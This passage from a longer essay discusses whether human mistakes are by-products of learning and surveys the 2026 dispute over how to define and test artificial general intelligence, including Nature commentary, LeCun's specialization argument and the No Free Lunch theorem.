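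Thomas distinguishes explicit errors, such as a robot falling over when it tries to sit, from the implicit errors that cause them, such as a flaw in the robot's model of its own balance. Some implicit errors are unreachable, because the system has no way to represent the correct alternative. For example, a system that can record only which events occur together may record that a rooster crows before each sunrise, but it cannot represent the idea that the sun would still rise if the rooster were silenced.

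Thomas thinks language models have this problem, since training only adjusts a model within a fixed range of possibilities. When a model seems to produce a new insight in conversation, Thomas gives much of the credit to the person, who asks probing questions, rejects bad answers and builds on good ones. This account fits many chats, but it is less convincing for systems that test their own guesses, for example by writing a program and running it.

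Popper's account gives value to guessing and correction, so even if he is right, it does not follow that mistakes themselves are valuable. People learn from a refuted guess only if they could not have known beforehand that it was false. A mathematician who sees at once that a conjecture fails loses nothing by dropping it.

A small example seems to count against Popper's more radical claim, which Thomas accepts, that observations never support the part of a theory that goes beyond them. Suppose two ravens may each be black or white, and someone gives a probability of 0.4 to both being black, 0.4 to both being white, and 0.1 to each mixed case. The chance that the second raven is black starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 if the first is black, so the first raven seems to be evidence about the second. Thomas's best reply is that the support came from the starting probabilities, which somebody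 had to guess. If all four cases had started at 0.25, seeing the first raven would not have changed the chance that the second was black. Learners therefore need assumptions before they can learn anything from data, and those assumptions may be wrong.

### A false assumption that improves the answer

An assumption can be wrong and still useful. Suppose a commuter wants to estimate the average length of a new bus trip. The true average is 21 minutes, but single trips vary with a variance of 4, so they are typically about two minutes off. The commuter assumes 20 minutes before the first trip. After two trips, the commuter could use the plain average of the two times or the midpoint between that average and 20.

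Statisticians split the expected squared error of such a method into two parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the method's average answer is from the truth, and variance is how much its answers change from one sample to another. The plain average has no bias, and its variance after two trips is 4/2 = 2. The halfway method gives 20.5 on average, a bias of 0.5, which adds 0.5² = 0.25 to its expected squared error. It moves only half as far from 20 as the plain average does, which divides the variance by four and leaves 0.5.

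| Trips | Error of the plain average | Error of the halfway method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.25 + 0.08 = 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26 |

The assumption of 20 minutes is equally false in every row. It cuts the error by more than half after two trips, makes no difference after 12, and makes the error more than six times as large after 100. Even after two trips, it helps only if it is roughly right. If the true average were 25 minutes, the halfway method's error would be 6.75, compared with 2 without the assumption.

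A learner can get the benefit and avoid the later harm by trusting its data more as they accumulate. In this example the best weight to put on the average of n trips is n/(n + 4), which has the same form as the confidence formula in Wang's reasoning system. With two trips the weight is 1/3 and the error falls to 0.67. With 100 trips the weight is 0.96 and the error is just under 0.04. The commuter cannot know the exact weight, because it depends on how wrong the first guess was. But nobody needs to keep going halfway to 20 after a hundred trips, and people who do something similar have a fault with no statistical justification.

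Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, use this reasoning to defend human rules of thumb. They fitted curves of increasing flexibility to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London. More flexible curves matched the sample better, but beyond moderate flexibility they predicted other days worse because they had also matched the sample's random variation. They repeated this with invented temperatures that followed a known curve. A curve too simple to match the true one predicted better than a much more flexible curve that could have matched it exactly.

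They found the same pattern in judgements people might make. To guess which of two cities is larger, a rule called take-the-best checks the most reliable clue first, such as whether the city has a team in the top soccer league. If only one city has a team, the rule picks that city and ignores every other clue. Across 20 studies, on subjects from biology to economics, take-the-best predicted more accurately than multiple regression, the standard statistical method for weighing many clues at once. Regression was more accurate only on the data used to fit it. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 clues, compared with 7.7 for regression.

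Gigerenzer and Brighton call every such rule a bet on what the world is like, and some of these bets fail. In one artificial environment, take-the-best did worse than a version of itself that accounted for how the clues were related. Gigerenzer and Brighton also point out that machine learning has many examples of biased methods that predict better, so this advantage is not unique to human minds. Their argument is strong for learners with few observations, which people often are. A language model trained on a large part of what people have written is closer to the bottom row of the table, except on subjects about which little has been written.

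### Is forgetting a feature?

The neuroscientists Blake Richards and Paul Frankland argued in 2017 that forgetting, which looks like a plain weakness, improves decisions. According to their summary, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Forgetting Can Make You Smarter*, forgetting reduces the influence of outdated information and keeps the brain from fitting itself too closely to particular past events, as the over-flexible curves did with temperatures. *The importance of forgetting* describes their comparison of forgetting with dropout, in which engineers randomly remove parts of a neural network during training so that it doesn't overfit.

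Yalnizyan-Carson and Richards (2022), in *Forgetting Enhances Episodic Control With Structured Memories*, tested the idea on simulated agents that searched for a reward in four small mazes. An agent stored how well each move had turned out in each square, and when its memory was full it overwrote the entry it had updated least recently. Agents could forget a large share of the squares without doing any worse, and moderate forgetting made them slightly better. This depended on neighbouring squares having similar codes, so that an agent that had forgotten one could rely on its memory of the next.

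The evidence from living brains supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. Yalnizyan-Carson and Richards mention people who remember almost everything that has happened to them and who say this is a burden. They also cite experiments in which animals treated so that they could not forget normally were worse at generalizing, though the treatments may have had other effects on the brain.

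Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar claim about language models on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025. "We're not actually that good at memorization, which is actually a feature," he said of people, because it forces them to look for general patterns. A language model can recite a random string after seeing it once or twice in training, which no person can do. Karpathy suspects that all this memorized text distracts the models. He would prefer a small "cognitive core" that can reason, detect gaps in its knowledge, and look up what it lacks. He offered this as an intuition, not an experimental result.

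The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, doubts that knowledge gets in the way of intelligence. He thinks a version of himself that was equally smart but knew far less would be "kind of dumb".

Karpathy's own proposal suggests that forgetting is not essential, since the facts would still exist in a store that the core could search. The benefit comes from keeping details out of the part of the system that generalizes. A brain may have to lose the details to do that, whereas a computer can store them elsewhere. *Memory instability as a gateway to generalization* describes another way to generalize without losing anything, in which a learner compares its memories and strengthens the features that recur. The agents in the mazes might have done as well by giving old entries less weight instead of deleting them, though the experiment did not test that.

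### Mistakes that teach nothing

Many human errors are not by-products of learning. Raymond Panko, who collects studies of human error, gives an error rate of about 1.5% for multiplying five-digit numbers. Dropping a carry is not a bold guess, and it does not prevent overfitting. The same is true of errors from tiredness. Lies are deliberate, so they are not mistakes by the person telling them.

In *Humans versus Machines*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes that people say false things because they lie, misremember, fail to think something through, take drugs or have a mental disorder. He argues that nobody wants to build these causes of error into a machine, since "the goal of AGI is not to recreate humans" but to build machines that reason and plan reliably about many things. He concludes that nobody who aspires to AGI should be reassured when a system's errors superficially resemble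 ours.

Marcus also thinks the resemblance is superficial. A language model has no motive to lie and never gets tired. It puts together likely words, and the same process produces both its true and its false statements. He also wrote that language models are incapable of checking their own work, which is now out of date. Models that reason before answering do check their work to some extent, as DeepSeek-R1 did when it spelled out a word to count its letters. His point about consolation doesn't depend on that claim.

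Barros (2025) takes nearly the opposite position in *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate*, arguing that brains and language models both fill gaps by prediction, so hallucination is an inherent feature of intelligence: "A system that never hallucinates is a system that never infers, imagines, or innovates." The paper compares the literature on both and contains no experiment.

Marcus writes that the same process lets language models generalize and makes them hallucinate, which is close to Barros's main claim. Barros infers that designers should manage hallucinations and perhaps make them more like human ones, while Marcus infers that they should build a different kind of system that stores facts explicitly. They therefore disagree about whether another design could generalize equally well without the false statements, and comparing people with today's models cannot settle that.

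Barros's own example of a walker in a dark wood weakens the stronger claim. The walker half-sees what may be a figure among the trees. That guess is useful if someone is there, and the walker can turn on a light or ask a companion before treating it as fact.

### Do machines make the same mistakes?

If machines that learn very differently from people made the same errors, that would be some evidence that the errors come from learning itself. The best-known comparison is *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022), which studied how beliefs interfere with logic. For example, when told that all students read and that some readers write essays, people often accept the conclusion that some students write essays. The conclusion does not follow, because the essay writers might all be non-students. People are much less likely to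 accept an argument of the same form that concludes that some students are professors.

In the Wason selection task, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Checking the rule requires turning over the D and the 7, because a D behind the 7 would break it. Most people choose the D and the 3. They do far better when the cards show drinks and ages and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21.

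Lampinen and colleagues wrote new versions of these problems, so that models could not have memorized the answers, and gave them to people and to several language models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2. People and every model judged the arguments more accurately when belief favored the right answer. The models were also less confident about the arguments that took people longer.

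People and models differed more on the card task. Everyone had to choose exactly two cards, and people overall did no better than chance, although the slowest 15% did better when the rules were realistic. The models generally outperformed people. They chose the two cards named in the rule less often than people did, but more often chose an irrelevant card like the F.

Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for why people and models share a bias toward believable conclusions. Models may have copied it from the human writing they learned from. Or people and models may both have acquired it because believable conclusions are mostly true, so relying on belief usually helps. The bias would be a by-product of learning only under the second explanation, and the experiment could not show which is correct. To find out, researchers would have to change what a model learns from and see whether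 the bias changes.

Belief bias has nearly disappeared from good recent models, at least on short arguments. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, gave 160 arguments to 14 models and compared their accuracy when logic and belief agreed with their accuracy when they conflicted. The gap averaged 10.81 percentage points but was under 2 points in the four most accurate models, which included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

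The average is less reliable than the result for the best models, because Poddar and colleagues grouped nonsense-word conclusions with unbelievable ones. Their totals imply that 58 of the 78 "conflict" arguments were valid and 64 of the 82 "agreement" arguments were invalid. A program that always answered "invalid" would get 26% of the first group right and 78% of the second, a gap of 52 points that has nothing to do with whether the conclusions were believable. Llama 3.2 3B, which had the largest gap at 47 points, recognized only 16% of the valid arguments, so much of its apparent bias may be a tendency to answer "invalid". The four best models got at least 99% of all the arguments right, so they showed little bias, if any.

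Harder problems still produce errors, and the pattern of those errors can be informative. Suppose two systems each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would share about 4 wrong answers, so sharing 15 would suggest that they approach the questions in similar ways. *Mistakes as Epistemic Signatures*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that even such counts are too coarse and that researchers need a typology of errors that works for any kind of agent. It proposes a framework rather than a measurement.

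In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) did this kind of detailed comparison on Chollet's first set of puzzles, using a dataset of attempts by more than 1,700 people. For each wrong answer, a language model changed a few lines of a program that solves the puzzle correctly. The researchers kept the changed program only if it produced exactly the same wrong grid as the person. The method reproduced 49% of the human errors they examined. It can only find near misses, since it begins from the correct rule.

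The programs that reproduced human errors were simpler than the correct ones. On the 400 training puzzles they were 19% shorter, whereas the same procedure shortened programs by only 5% when the answer was right. In one puzzle, the correct rule is to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer coloured the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. About 21% of the errors that programs could reproduce came from rules that fitted only some of the examples. These rules matched the first examples more often than the last, as if people had settled on an idea early and stopped checking. Another 1.7% came from rules that fitted every example but gave a different answer to the test.

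The same procedure reproduced between 51% and 63% of the errors of two language models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The models also oversimplified, but less when they reasoned longer. On the 56 puzzles that people and all the models sometimes got wrong, GPT-OSS-120B's error programs were 29% shorter than the comparison programs when it reasoned briefly and 19% shorter when it reasoned at length. With longer reasoning, its accuracy on the full set rose from 25% to 72%. People average about 60% on a first attempt.

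People and models both seem to oversimplify when effort is limited, but they tended to fail on different puzzles. The correlation between the puzzles' difficulty for people and for each model was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between models. Neither model is among the strongest of 2026, which solve nearly all of these puzzles.

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, point out that institutions have long experience of preventing and catching human errors. Casinos rotate their dealers because people get careless after doing one job for too long, and hospitals count surgical instruments. Human errors also cluster, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. Schneier and Sanders write that a language model may be as likely to make a calculus mistake as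 to suggest that cabbages eat goats, and equally confident in both.

Their essay contains no measurements, and the puzzle study suggests that model errors are less random than they describe. Some models now also decline questions that they cannot answer. But their practical worry is justified, because the puzzles people find hard are a poor guide to the ones a model will get wrong. They suggest, among other things, training models to make more human-like mistakes. That could make supervision easier, but it would not make the models more intelligent.

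### What it costs to remove a mistake

One test for many of these cases is whether removing the mistake would make the learner worse at something that matters, given the same data and the same amount of computation. If it would, the mistake is a by-product of how it learns. If not, the mistake is a defect.

The commuter's mistake after two bus trips is a by-product of learning, since giving up the false assumption would raise the expected error from 0.75 to 2. The puzzle-solver whose rule fits every example can't correct the mistake without another example. The one who stopped after two examples could have caught the error by checking the third. Checking takes effort, so someone with many puzzles and little time might reasonably skip it, but skipping it is a defect when there is time to spare.

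Belief bias looks like a defect in language models, because researchers have reduced it without retraining them. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, recorded a model's internal activity on arguments it judged correctly and on arguments where plausibility had misled it. They then added a multiple of the average difference to the model's activity as it worked on new arguments. In Llama 3.1 8B, their measure of the bias fell from 30.8 to 14.0 and accuracy rose from 78.3% to 85.1%. In Gemma 2 9B, the bias fell from 8.5 to 1.9, but accuracy also fell, from 85.0% to 83.3%. Two of the eight models did not respond to this method without worked examples in the prompt, though a version that adapted to each argument helped with unresponsive models. The models' general language ability hardly changed.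 The method does need some extra data, in the form of arguments with known answers.

*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on the same problem, avoids the bias in the logical step by using a theorem prover for that step. A language model translates the argument into symbols, and the prover checks whether the argument is valid without using any information about students or professors.

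The test can also give different results for a person and a machine. To stop making multiplication errors, a person would need a lot of practice or time for checking, which they could use for something else, whereas a machine can call a calculator. The same error may therefore be a reasonable trade-off for a person and a plain defect in a machine. This is a good reason not to copy all human errors, even if every one of them made sense for people.

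The test requires a rival design for comparison, so a mistake that looks unavoidable today may turn out to be a defect if someone finds a better method. The result also depends on which tasks are checked for worse performance. Valentino and colleagues found that the benefit of their adjustment carried over only partly to other kinds of reasoning. A model that ignored plausibility everywhere would judge formal arguments well, but it might do worse at deciding what to believe, where a conclusion's plausibility is often good evidence for it.

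## Is the human the right yardstick? The dispute of early 2026

Even if many human mistakes are plain defects, people can still cite them as a reason not to disqualify a machine for its mistakes. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February comment in the journal Nature, while arguing that language models already have general intelligence. But in the same month Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and three co-authors argued that people are not generally intelligent, so nobody should build a definition around them.

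### Sufficient breadth and depth

The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the machine learning researcher Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They refine it to "having sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*). Breadth is ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. Depth is strong performance within those domains, so chatting about physics without being able to solve a physics problem would not count.

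They put no number on "sufficient" because they think any exact threshold would be arbitrary. They rely on clear cases instead. People have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator does not, however well it calculates.

Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the University of California, describes its three tiers of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, enough to pass Turing's test. The second is gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which the comment does not require because few people achieve it. The comment concludes that the leading language models had reached the first two tiers.

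They accept this sort of evidence because it is the only sort we have for people. We judge whether people are intelligent by their conversation and behaviour, and usually on much weaker evidence than an olympiad medal.

Chen and colleagues at least state their standard. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced the arrival of AGI in September 2026 without giving a definition or a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out.

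The second tier is the weak point. Hassabis complained that models win olympiad medals and then make mistakes on high-school problems, and if he is right, a medal is weaker evidence about a machine than about a person. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) calls this combination of superhuman ability and errors that few humans would make "strange intelligence". *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the comment, goes further and calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities", so that the answer to the question in the comment's title is yes in one sense and no in another.

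### Which human traits count?

Chen and colleagues argue that several things people have and language models lack are inessential to general intelligence. Language models have no body, but a bodiless alien who talked to us by radio would still be intelligent, and Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Language models do not set their own goals, but the Oracle of Delphi, as Chen and colleagues imagine it, would be intelligent even though it only answered questions. Language models need far more data than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain strength plays as well as one who reached it in one.

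They argue that hallucination does not disqualify a machine, because people also have false memories, cognitive biases and perceptual illusions, and often assert them confidently. They let human fallibility help the machine's case, but they do not count its lack of a human body, human goals or quick learning against it.

Most of this is consistent, though it looks like having it both ways. If people are a clear case of general intelligence, nothing they lack, including perfect reliability, can be necessary for it. But it does not follow that everything they have is necessary. A robin is a clear case of a bird, which shows that birds can be small, but not that they must have red breasts.

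The same reasoning excuses a machine only for mistakes of about the kind and frequency that people make. If generally intelligent people get 10% of questions in their own field wrong, then a 10% error rate is compatible with general intelligence. It doesn't follow that a 40% error rate is, or that a generally intelligent system could confidently give the birthday of someone it has never come across. The argument therefore refutes the requirement that a machine never err, but not the milder reliability standard. A reader commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* compared human errors with those of language models. A philosophy professor can say roughly where their knowledge is weak and will probably make mistakes there, whereas the reader thought a language model's errors would be completely unpredictable. That claim was too strong even in February, but the comparison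 is the right one to make. The excuse matters less for the best models of late 2026, which decline many of the questions they would get wrong.

Chen and colleagues' argument about the body is less consistent. Another reader, Daniel Story, pointed out that they first describe AGI by the tasks humans can do, then call it an anthropocentric bias to require some of those tasks. They could answer that moving about is not a cognitive task. That is hard to maintain for tasks like finding a route through a crowded kitchen, although such abilities could fairly be called a small part of the whole. Their second definition, by breadth and depth, avoids the problem because it requires no particular human ability.

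The chess analogy is their weakest reply. It shows only that two players of the same strength are equally good at chess, but the question was about intelligence. If one player needed a year to reach that strength and the other needed ten, most people would expect the first to learn Go faster too. Chollet based his definition of intelligence on that difference in learning speed.

A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) made a related complaint about resources. Chen and colleagues do not expect a machine to match number theorists and physicists in their own fields, because no person has mastered every field. But no person has a machine's memory, energy or access to data, and the commenter would expect someone who did to do at least as well. The commenter likened the argument to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's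 and announcing that "we achieved flight". The complaint is fair if intelligence means achieving a lot with few resources, but it has no force against a definition based only on what a system can do, which is the kind Chen and colleagues chose.

### Same answers, different processes

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of their reply in Nature, that claims that AGI has arrived redefine the term. They say it originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that recent claims replace this with high benchmark scores.

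The history only partly supports Quattrociocchi and his co-authors. Goertzel did want a name for broad ability rather than skill at one task. But Gubrud had earlier defined AGI as machines that could stand in for a human mind in nearly any industrial or military operation, which is a standard of performance. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors also cite Legg and Hutter, who were defining intelligence, not AGI, and who did not care how a system got its results. A vast table of stored answers would meet Legg and Hutter's definition if it worked.

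That is awkward, because the other half of the reply is about how systems get their results. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could do the same with new photographs. Quattrociocchi and colleagues do not think this shows that pigeons reason abstractly, and for the same reason they warn against reading too much into a language model's correct answers.

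Their best evidence is a 2025 study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The final ratings often agreed. When the evidence was mixed, however, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings even when the material was explicitly uncertain. I read this as a difference in behaviour as well as in process, because anyone who recorded confidence along with the ratings would see it. The study therefore supports testing more kinds of behaviour, especially calibration, more strongly than it supports the claim that behaviour cannot settle the matter.

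The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes that stronger claim in the comments on Daily Nous. A large enough lookup table could handle any typed conversation, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Maudlin still treats behaviour as evidence. When we call another person intelligent, we are inferring the best explanation of what they do, given that we already know they have a human brain and grew up among people. We know different things about a computer, so the same behaviour may support a different conclusion.

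Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, turns this into a rule that establishing AGI requires showing behaviour that a system's known mechanism cannot fully explain. The engineers who built language models know that they work by statistically predicting text, and Vannacci thinks this explains their behaviour without reference to intelligence. The rule is too strict, because if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, it would remove our reason for calling people intelligent. Bergen also disputes the premise, and told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems.

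Later events have weakened the reply's evidence from mathematics. In February it cited Terence Tao's view that AI proofs of some problems posed by Paul Erdős came mainly from rapidly searching and recombining known techniques. In September, as Mondaq's *Special Edition* reported, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Settling that question, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, would be close to what Chen and colleagues put in their third tier. It would not answer the stronger part of the objection, which concerned how reliable the model is on easier work.

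### Is Magnus Carlsen good at chess?

Everyone in that exchange assumed that people are generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues mention the view that no human is, but set it aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse". That view had a prominent defender in LeCun, who dismissed the concept of general intelligence on a podcast in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He thinks human intelligence is highly specialized and only seems general to us.

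LeCun developed the argument with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder et al., 2026). Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. He is superb compared with other people but not with the best programs, and writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult. They conclude that people are bad at chess, that Carlsen is much less bad than the rest of us, and that we call him good only because we judge by human standards. According to LeCun, people are bad at chess because it rewards searching through a huge tree of possible moves, which human memory cannot hold.

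The distinction Chen and colleagues draw between depth and breadth is useful here. The example shows that human ability at chess has a low ceiling, but not that people can learn only a narrow range of things. People learn chess even though it did not exist while the human brain was evolving. Hassabis made a similar point in his answer to LeCun, saying it was amazing that people had invented chess at all with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. GreaterWrong's *General intelligence* makes the point with animals. A bee is born able to build hives and a beaver to build dams, while a person can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure inside.

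### Two axes and three tests

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI along two axes. The first, capability, separates systems that can do tasks from systems that can learn to do them. The second, scope, has four settings: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, and anything important that humans can do. Legg and Hutter's definition is about doing tasks in any environment that a computer could simulate. OpenAI's is also about doing tasks, but only economically valuable human work. Goldfeder and colleagues want a definition that is about learning and covers anything important, whether or not humans can do it.

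They then ask whether each definition is feasible, internally consistent and assessable, and find that every well-known one fails at least one test.

| Definition | Their objection | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Not feasible, because no finite system can be strong in every computable environment | The measure is a scale, so a system can score well without mastering everything |
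| Chollet | Not consistent, because he calls human intelligence "general" only in a limited sense | He states the limit openly |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not consistent, because human abilities are not general, and also too narrow | "General" can mean broad |
| OpenAI | Not assessable, because the list of tasks keeps growing | Testers could use a sample of jobs, as Nilsson did |

OpenAI's sentence appears twice in their own table, once with Morris and colleagues as the source, and it fails a different test each time.

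The objection about consistency is mostly about the word "general". A general hospital does not treat every illness, and nobody finds the name contradictory. Goldfeder and colleagues expect this reply and say that the wording matters when it describes the goal of a whole field, because people who believe that humans are general will aim to imitate humans. That is a reasonable worry about Turing's game, but it applies less well to Chollet's formula, which does not reward imitation.

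### General or universal?

Before the paper existed, Hassabis replied on X to LeCun's podcast remarks, saying that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in what it is learning. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, the idealized computers Turing described in the 1930s, so in theory their architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk posted "Demis is right".

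In the paper, Goldfeder and colleagues answer that they are not confusing universal intelligence with general intelligence. Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's theory, means acting intelligently in all computable environments, and general intelligence, in Hassabis's sense, means being able to adapt to any computable task given enough time and resources. They deny that people have either, because even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they do not consider obvious, a person has limited memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

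A calculation supports their claim about the fraction. A picture made of 30 black or white squares can take 2^30 forms, or about 1.07 billion. A rule that sorts such pictures into "yes" and "no" must give an answer for each one, so there are 2 to the power of 1.07 billion possible rules. A memory of a billion bits can hold any one of at most 2 to the power of one billion rules, which is less than one in 2^73,000,000 of the total.

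But the same calculation applies to every machine anyone could build, including the kind that Goldfeder and colleagues recommend. Nearly all of these rules are also patternless lists, with no description shorter than the list itself, and nobody would want to learn one.

Hassabis's sense of "general" has the opposite fault. A person with a pencil and endless paper and time can carry out any computer program, but so can a cheap laptop with endless memory, so this ability does not distinguish a brain from a laptop. Learning is harder than carrying out instructions, and his claim about it is too strong if he meant it literally. No program that makes predictions can learn a sequence built to contradict it, and if brains are approximately Turing machines, they have the same limitation.

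So almost any computer passes Hassabis's test, at least in its ability to run programs, while nothing could pass the test in the paper. A comparison of degree seems more useful than either.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues base much of their case on David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 version of the No Free Lunch theorem. They summarize it as the claim that no single learning algorithm or optimization strategy works best for every problem.

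For example, someone looks at a lamp once a day. The lamp is lit on the first day, and after the second day a learner has to predict the third. One learner predicts that the lamp will be the same as on the second day, and another predicts the opposite. A third continues the pattern, expecting no change if the lamp stayed the same over the first two days and another change if it did not.

| Days 1, 2 and 3 | Same as yesterday | Opposite of yesterday | Continue the pattern |
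|---|---|---|---|
| on, on, on | right | wrong | right |
| on, on, off | wrong | right | wrong |
| on, off, on | wrong | right | right |
| on, off, off | right | wrong | wrong |

Each learner is right in two cases out of four, and no other rule could do better. Whatever happened on the first two days, one possible history continues with the lamp on and one with the lamp off, so any prediction is right in exactly one. The four histories that start with the lamp off give the same result. In general, averaged over all possible problems with equal weight, every learner does equally well at predicting cases it has not seen.

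Equal weight is a strong assumption. It means that after any two days the lamp is as likely to be on as off, so nobody could learn anything from the past, and a protein specialist would do no better than chance. Suppose instead that every lamp is either steady or alternates from day to day, which leaves only the first and third rows of the table. The learner that continues the pattern is then right both times, and each of the others is right once. It matches the first learner on steady lamps and the second on alternating lamps, so it is more general than either without being worse at anything they do well.

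The theorem therefore does not support the paper's main recommendation, that the AI that folds proteins should be a different one from the AI that folds laundry, because it concerns the average over all possible problems. It places no limit on how well one learner can do on two problems that people care about. It does show that a learner needs some assumption about the world. The pattern-follower, for example, succeeds only because steady and alternating lamps suit it. Goldfeder and colleagues also write that performance gains require assumptions about the class of problems, and Hassabis had conceded something close to this.

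The paper's second argument, about resources, is different from the theorem and better, though the paper presents it as a restatement. A system that divides a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. In the lamp example, the pattern-follower has to remember two days and the others only one, so a learner that can remember only one day would have to specialize. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite cases of "negative transfer", in which training one network on several tasks makes it worse at some of them.

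But the argument about energy assumes that effort spent on one task does nothing for the others, and its proponents acknowledge that tasks with a common structure can help one another. Reading helps with law, cooking and chess. Whether sharing or competition matters more has to be settled case by case. In chess, the more general method won. If Anyone Builds It's *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* notes that Deep Blue could not play checkers, whereas a variant of the algorithm that mastered Go broke records in chess and also excelled at Atari games. Both sides can cite this example, because the algorithm was general but each trained player was a specialist.

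### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) in place of AGI. An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. It need not be good at any of these tasks beforehand. They measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills.

They say their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they refuse to call it general and reject his view that researchers should measure progress against people. They point out that systems that improve by playing against themselves can surpass human performance without imitating people.

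SAI has trouble passing its proponents' own three tests. They leave "utility" undefined, and a tester who wants to measure speed still has to choose which new skills to time, from a list as open-ended as the one they criticized in OpenAI's definition. Feasibility is doubtful if one reads "any task" strictly. A careful person never loses at noughts and crosses, so a machine can do better only by playing faster. Testing whether a machine can "exceed" humans at a task also still requires knowing how well humans do it.

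Human performance plays a smaller role here than in Chollet's work. It sets the level the machine must reach, and nobody compares the machine's rate of learning with a person's.

In the Nature comment, Chen and colleagues cite human biases as a reason to tolerate a machine's mistakes. Goldfeder and colleagues, following research on human judgement, describe the same biases as habits that were often sensible for our ancestors but cause errors now, and they see an opportunity to build systems that excel where people are weak. Since the point of their definition is to do better than people, "people do it too" is no excuse for a mistake, though they do not demand a machine without errors.

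They are harsher about the errors of language models, which write one small piece of text at a time. LeCun argues that if each piece has a chance e of going wrong, a text of n pieces has a (1 − e)^n chance of being entirely right. With e at 1%, that is about 37% for 100 pieces and about one in 23,000 for 1,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one, but models that check their work while reasoning do recover, at least sometimes.

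The two proposals show that the idea of a machine that "learns like a human" has two separate parts, that people are the standard and that learning is what should be measured. Chen and colleagues keep people as the standard and say that the speed of learning does not matter. Goldfeder and colleagues use people only to set the target level of performance and make the speed of learning the whole measure. LeCun has kept to this view, and The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports him citing a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know." A definition can test how a system handles the unfamiliar without requiring the system to handle it as a person would.

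Giving up the comparison with people makes it more important to say what "speed" means. Suppose a program reaches a certain strength at chess after 40 million practice games, all played in one day, and a teenager reaches the same strength after 4,000 games over four years. The program learned about 1,460 times faster measured in days, but the teenager learned 10,000 times faster measured in games. Chollet's formula counts information, so it would count most of that practice against the program, though it would also count whatever the teenager knew at the start against them. Goldfeder and colleagues write of speed and efficiency "under realistic resource constraints" without saying which resource they mean.

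## Learning speed measured against people, March to December 2026

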